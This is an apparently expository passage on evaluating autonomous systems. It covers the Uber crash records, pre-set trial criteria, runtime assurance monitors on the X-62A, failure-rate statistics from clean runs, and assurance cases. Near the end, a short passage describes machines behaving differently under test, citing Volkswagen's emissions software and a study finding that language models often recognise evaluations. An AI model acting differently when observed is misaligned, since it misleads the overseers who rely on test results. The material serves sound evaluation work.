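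| Possible explanation | NTSB's findings |
|---|---|
| The software mistook Herzberg for a harmless object, such as a plastic bag | It did mislabel her, but as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object |
| It misjudged where she was in relation to the road | NTSB reports no such error |
| It predicted that she would be out of the way in time | It predicted that she would stay still or travel along the left lane |
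| It recognised the hazard but left the response to the driver because of false alarms | This happened only in the last 1.2 seconds, and the label was still wrong |

Parts of the first, third and fourth explanations were correct. An engineer tracing the fault stage by stage would start with perception, which produced the wrong labels. But better labels alone would not have changed the braking rules or the prediction module, which did not assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk.

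None of the four explanations covers the safety driver. Sparrow and colleagues wrote only that the driver had been unable to intervene, and they couldn't have learned why from the world model.

### What emerges when the records are joined

Engineers could have found the discarded history, the wrong predictions and the suppressed braking from the log alone, and a supervisor could have found Vasquez's long downward glances from the video alone. Both faults existed before the crash, and correcting either might have prevented it.

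The video shows that the operator was looking down for almost the whole time that the software was tracking Herzberg. An evaluator with only the log might take the absence of a takeover as a sign that the operator was watching and had seen no danger. On video, the operator's final glance looks like the many others that ended safely. This one didn't because the software had no valid prediction of Herzberg's path during those five seconds, which only the log shows.

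Combining the records also reveals a flaw in how work was divided between the software and the operator. The software left emergencies to the operator, but nothing in the car checked whether she was watching the road. The camera was recording her, but neither the software nor anyone at Uber was using the images at the time.

Most of those last six seconds belong in the "neither warns" group of the four-way comparison of warnings. The system sounded no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator didn't touch the controls until 0.02 seconds before. The recordings contained evidence of danger, but nobody had set up an alarm to respond to it.

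### Causes and responsibility

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed by inadequately assessing safety risks, overseeing operators ineffectively, and failing to adequately address automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it usually works. It attributed all three failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture.

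Two further factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing by Arizona's transport department.

This statement doesn't mention the changing labels or the suppressed braking. The NTSB covers them in separate findings, including that Uber had not adequately managed the risk of its software's known limitations, and that the braking rules and the disabled Volvo systems had made testing more dangerous. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, but a reader would blame the operator after seeing only the first sentence of the probable cause, or the machine after seeing only the software findings.

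Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the criminal case dealt only with the operator, Vasquez. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, NHPR reports. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

### Uber's later changes

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed both the software and the supervision:

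- The software kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it could brake to soften an unavoidable impact. Uber also quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up, so the car could reach 7 metres per second squared in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4.
- Volvo's collision warning and automatic brakes stayed on, after Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking commands took priority.
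- Each car carried two operators, and a new camera system sounded a chime when the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. It also sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video.

If the chime had sounded after three seconds, Vasquez would have heard it seven times in the three minutes before the crash. Her supervisor would also have had grounds to act much earlier, after the 26.5-second glance on the first lap.

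Uber also reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. It reported that the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking with more than four seconds left. This is good evidence that the changes addressed this failure, but the test was Uber's own, on a case its engineers had already studied. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the braking delay. That result came from driving at up to 25 mph, so it doesn't show how often the car would brake unnecessarily at the 45 mph it had been allowed to reach in Tempe.

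## From trial records to a verdict

Uber had videos of its operator's long downward glances but did not act on them before the crash. Records can change a trial only if the team has agreed on who will review them, how soon, and which results will lead to which decision. After a run, evaluators can stop the trial, repeat runs that produced no usable evidence, extend the trial to harder conditions, or approve the system for a stated use.

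### Criteria fixed before the trial

Suppose a team is testing a driverless shuttle on a dry daytime route with a safety driver aboard. Before the first run, it could write down criteria like these (the figures are invented):

| What the team checks | Criterion | Decision if a run doesn't meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission result | The shuttle completes the route and stays at least 1.5 metres from every pedestrian | Stop the trial and trace the fault |
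| Internal warning signs | The software never loses track of a pedestrian within 40 metres | Pause, and rerun the moment in a simulator with less room to spare |
| Crew state | The safety driver never looks away from the road for more than two seconds | Halt the run, and count it against the claim that the driver can supervise |
| Recording | Both records are complete, and their clocks agree to within 0.1 seconds | Repeat the run |

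The plan must also name who may halt a run. The safety driver can act fastest, but a test engineer watching the log may notice a lost track that has no outward sign. Each should be able to halt the run without the other's agreement, because an unnecessary halt wastes only one run. The Department of Defense suggests emergency stop buttons in the testers' interface.

When a system is too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly, Porter and colleagues recommend expanding what it is allowed to do in small steps, as hospitals do with medical residents. Testers first approve the least risky ability for use under supervision. While using it, the system also records what it would have done with riskier abilities, and testers use those records to decide what to allow next. The Department of Defense describes a similar approach, task-based certification, in which approval covers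 particular tasks and expands as the system matures. The shuttle could carry passengers in dry daylight while evaluators were still testing it in rain.

Each step needs its own entry requirements, because a new setting can reveal faults that did not appear in the previous one. When Hobbs and colleagues ran their satellite controller on the flight processor with a simulator attached, they found an error in its pointing commands. They also had to make the controller issue commands less often so that the satellite could settle between movements.

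### Runtime assurance

Some criteria have to take effect faster than a person can act, so testers leave them to a runtime assurance monitor, which sits between the controlling software and the vehicle. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that engineers design the monitor separately, so they can design it for safety and the controller for performance. For example, the F-16's ground collision avoidance system rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground.

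That system switches abruptly from the pilot's commands to its own. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor for the X-62A that blends the two. It continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre immediately, in this case a level 180-degree turn. The smallest margin to any limit during that manoeuvre is *h*. While *h* is positive, the monitor calculates a weight, λ, and a blended command:

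λ = e^(−βh)

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

When no margin remains, λ is 1 and the backup manoeuvre takes over completely. The constant β determines how early the blending becomes noticeable. Suppose engineers measure the margin in seconds and set β to 0.7. At a margin of ten seconds, λ is below 0.001, so the pilot's command passes through almost unchanged. At one second, λ is about 0.5, so if the pilot commands 3 g and the backup manoeuvre requires 1 g, the aircraft receives a command for 2 g.

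The researchers ran 14 tests during five flights in September 2024, in which a human pilot tried to exceed the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the monitor kept the aircraft between them. In another, the monitor capped the commanded load at 4 g, but the measured load briefly exceeded that by a fraction of a g because the aircraft took a moment to respond.

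Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, but one would have failed under a criterion that the measured load must never exceed 4 g. This is a good reason to specify the measurement and the tolerance in advance. The tests involved no AI agent, so they are evidence about the monitor rather than about any software it might supervise.

Takeovers by a monitor or a pilot leave the failure rate uncertain. Suppose they interrupt 10 of 100 runs, and 2 of the other 90 fail. Without the interruptions, anywhere from 2 to 12 runs could have failed. If evaluators discard the interrupted runs, they get a failure rate of 2.2 per cent, but this assumes that those runs were no more dangerous than the rest. They should report the full range, and can then try to narrow it with simulated replays.

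Blending makes the interruption harder to see because there may be no clear moment when the monitor takes over. A run could appear uninterrupted even though a tenth of every command came from the monitor. The log therefore needs to include the command the software requested, the command the vehicle received, and λ. A request to cross a limit is useful evidence about the software even when the monitor prevents the crossing.

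Monitors that adjust commands can still save test time. Hobbs and colleagues favour them for spacecraft because a run can continue near a limit instead of ending there. But the monitor needs testing too, and Tate warns in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (2019) that interactions between monitors and the main software add complexity. A monitor also enforces only the limits its designers specified. If they specified only speed and distance limits, it would not react to a car that stops safely at a red awning.

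### What zero interventions prove

In 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A in dogfights against F-16s with human pilots. Safety pilots aboard could disengage the AI, but never had to activate the safety switch during the dogfights (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). On earlier flights, two pilots switched between several agents to compare them. The programme's manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they never had to take control from the AI either (*First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*).

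The absence of takeovers is evidence that the agents did not often do anything obviously dangerous, because the safety pilots were experts whose own lives depended on noticing trouble. It doesn't show that the agents fought well, and officials classified the results. It also doesn't show that the agents followed every rule. DefenseScoop (2024) quotes the Department of Defense as saying that the team trained and tested the agents for compliance with flight limits, collision avoidance and combat training rules. A pilot could notice a minor breach of those rules and still see no need to take over.

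The pilots may also have had little time to prevent a collision. Kohler reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed and they had been flying straight at each other, they would have collided 1.1 seconds later. A pilot who left the switch alone at that distance may have judged the path safe or had no time to judge it.

### The rule of three

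The bound of 0.3 per cent for a thousand clean VENOM runs is an example of the rule of three, which works for any event, including a takeover. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p*, the event's probability on each run, that gives *n* independent runs a 5 per cent chance of all being clean:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

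After 30 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10 per cent, and after 300 it is about 1 per cent. If the true rate were above the bound, a series that long without a failure would occur less than 5 per cent of the time.

The event recorded for the X-62A is a takeover by the safety pilots, not a failure. If the pilots take over in only half of the runs that would otherwise fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is twice the bound on the takeover rate. After 300 runs without a takeover, the failure rate could then be as high as about 2 per cent, unless evaluators had another way to find the failures the pilots missed.

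The rule also requires comparable runs, but the X-62A's software kept changing. Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Engineers sometimes loaded a revised agent from a laptop beside the aircraft, or after takeoff. If all 21 flights had tested one unchanged system, with one comparable run each, the bound would be about 14 per cent. If the last version flew only once, the exact formula would give a bound of 95 per cent for that version.

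Earlier flights still provide some evidence about later versions, but how much depends on what changed. The Department of Defense recommends isolating safety-critical code, so that a change elsewhere needs only limited retesting. This works less well when engineers retrain a neural network, because retraining can alter its behaviour in any situation. Engineers can also plot failures across versions and project the trend. But most models used for this ignore changes in the environment, and they have no trend to fit if the record contains no failures.

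Similar scenarios also weaken the result, because the runs are not independent. Suppose a team completes 300 clean runs over ten days, and the weather on each day determines whether the system fails. The 300 runs then provide no more evidence than one run a day would, and the exact upper bound is 26 per cent instead of 1. More runs on the same days would not improve it. Testers would learn more from one run on each of 30 days than from 30 runs a day for ten days.

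### The X-62A's record in 2026

Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes two further test programmes that the US Air Force Test Pilot School ran on the aircraft in April 2026. In one, HAVE HEAT, AI agents used live infrared sensor data to intercept an airborne target. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, people had locked onto the targets in the earlier dogfights while the AI flew, but this time the AI did both.

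The other programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested another company's agent and stricter safety rules meant to keep the aircraft within limits set by its users. The Air Force is now fitting a new radar and expects to finish installation, ground tests and limited flights by the end of 2026. More elaborate tests should resume in early 2027.

These flights add a new ability to the record, but evaluators can't pool them with the dogfights to calculate a lower failure rate, because the agents, sensors and task were different. The 27 intercepts don't support a rule-of-three calculation on their own either, because the announcements report only completed intercepts, not how many the team attempted or whether a pilot ever took over.

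### Few crews, and unusually skilled ones

A trial may include hundreds of runs but only two pilots. If both notice a planted fault, that result is still compatible with only 22 per cent of all pilots noticing it, because two pilots picked at random would then both notice it about 5 per cent of the time (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). Repeating the test with the same two pilots would show how consistent they are, but not whether other pilots would react the same way.

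Test pilots also differ from most future operators. They may notice faults that others would miss, which makes the human-machine team look safer than it will be in service. They may also tolerate behaviour that would lead an ordinary operator to take over, which makes the software look more acceptable. Testers can bring ordinary operators into the simulator early, report each person's results separately, and leave time to test more people before approval.

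### Behaviour under observation

Crew members may pay closer attention when they know they are being recorded. Evaluators would then overestimate how well people will supervise the system in service. Long trials help because the novelty wears off, and evaluators can check whether attention declines between the first session and the last. If the system enters service with the same camera and alerts, the closer attention may also continue. However, a camera alone does not guarantee attention, as Uber's operator videos show.

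Machines can behave differently in tests as well. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that some of its diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and turned on full emissions controls only during those tests. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a trained model might learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI language models could tell if 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models at the time, had a ROC-AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. The study measured whether models could recognise a test when asked, so it doesn't show that recognising one changed their behaviour.

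The result applies only indirectly to physical trials. A flight controller that receives only speeds and angles has much less information about whether it is being tested than a language model reading a transcript. A driving model with cameras could pick up more clues, such as cones, crash dummies or the same few roads, and respond differently to them without any concept of a test. If its training included many runs on the test track, it might drive better there. Testers can remove these clues where possible, compare the trial log with logs from ordinary drives, and place cones and dummies along ordinary routes to see whether the driving changes.

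### Thresholds and signals that people can adjust

A team that chooses its threshold after seeing the results can make almost any system pass. Suppose the team wants 30 clean runs in a row, and the system fails one run in ten. The chance that the first 30 runs are all clean is about 4 per cent. But if the team restarts its count after every failure and allows up to 300 runs, the chance of a clean streak of 30 rises to about 75 per cent, even if its repairs have no effect. The team should fix the number of runs in advance, report every run, including abandoned ones, and explain why a repair justifies starting again.

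Developers can also adjust the system until it stops producing warning signs. For example, merging "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" into one label would stop the label changes seen in Uber's log, but the predictions could be just as bad. This can happen without dishonesty, because developers who treat fewer warnings as progress will tend to keep whatever changes reduce them.

Evaluators can guard against this by keeping some signals and scenarios hidden from the developers. After each major change, they can plant faults to check that the remaining signals still respond. They can also compare the software's predictions with outside measurements, since developers can't improve the result of that comparison by relabelling objects. If warnings fall by half but prediction errors stay the same, the change has probably suppressed warnings without improving the system.

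### Building an assurance case

Evaluators can combine this evidence in an assurance case, the kind of reasoned argument that the IDA researchers proposed in place of exhaustive testing. Tate emphasises that it needs both evidence and argument, since test results alone don't show why the next run should go well. The Department of Defense advises evaluators to divide the main claim into smaller ones until they can support each with specific evidence. They should also list and answer possible "defeaters", or reasons the argument might be wrong.

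For the shuttle, the main claim might be that it can carry passengers on its route in dry daylight with one trained safety driver. Both records then have a place in the argument:

| Smaller claim | Evidence from the machine | Evidence from the crew | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software predicts pedestrians' movements well enough to stop in time | Predictions compared with later positions | Takeovers near pedestrians, and the reasons drivers gave | Pedestrians whom neither the software nor the driver noticed |
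| The driver can correct the software's mistakes | Time between an error and the last chance to brake | Gaze, and reactions to planted faults | Drivers who expected the planted faults |
| The monitor stops the shuttle if both fail | Its response to planted faults | Whether drivers understand its actions and avoid overriding it | Braking limits that assume a better road surface |

The team uses each defeater to decide what to do next. Outside cameras could find pedestrians whom both the software and the driver missed, and measurements of the road surface could test the braking limits. If the team can't answer a defeater, it can narrow the claim, for example by lowering the speed limit, or postpone approval.

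The machine's record is especially useful for extending the argument to untested situations because, as Tate argues, the reasons behind a correct decision may still apply there. The crew's record supports the claim about supervision directly and the claim about predictions more weakly. If the operator later wants to remove the safety driver, the claim about supervision will no longer apply, and the evidence for the software and monitor will have to be sufficient without it.

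Assurance cases take time to build and maintain, and the Department of Defense acknowledges that overall confidence is hard to calculate when parts of the argument depend on judgement. A neat diagram can also make weak evidence look stronger. But a reader can see which evidence each claim depends on, and challenge one part without rejecting the rest.

### Trust readiness levels

An assurance case sets out why people should trust a system, but doesn't specify who has to be convinced. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) proposes a scale that does, developed with US space agencies. At each level, a particular group has to find the system's performance acceptable, and from level 2 the group must also understand it.

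| Level | Who has to accept the system | Under what conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Its designer | First as a concept, then when it performs the task |
| 3–4 | A tester | First on the task, then in several conditions, including some that could cause errors |
| 5–7 | An operator | In a simulated environment, then a relevant one, then an operational one |
| 8 | An operator | In several conditions, including some known to cause errors |
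| 9 | The whole community of operators | In several conditions |

A second scale measures the technical maturity of the autonomy, also from 1 to 9. Comparing the two scores shows whether the crew trusts the system more or less than its maturity warrants. Because the scales are separate, a team can't substitute a crew's enthusiasm for technical tests. The trust scale also shows how far a trial with a few experts is from general acceptance. The public evidence on the X-62A dogfights would support level 4 on the trust scale at most, because the people judging the agents were test pilots rather than the frontline pilots who might one day rely on them.

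The 2022 paper also describes ways for operators to gain trust in steps. NASA's AEGIS software, which selects targets for a Mars rover to study, at first planned observations without carrying them out, so that operators could check its choices. Similarly, two real spacecraft 50 kilometres apart could practise flying close together if their software received positions one kilometre apart.

The levels set no numerical thresholds for "acceptable" or "understandable", and the researchers expect the criteria to need further work. Operators can also agree and still be wrong, for example if a whole community accepts a system because its failures are rare or have no outward sign. Evaluators should therefore treat a high trust level as a record of who has accepted the system and under what conditions, and check the assurance case for evidence that those people are right.
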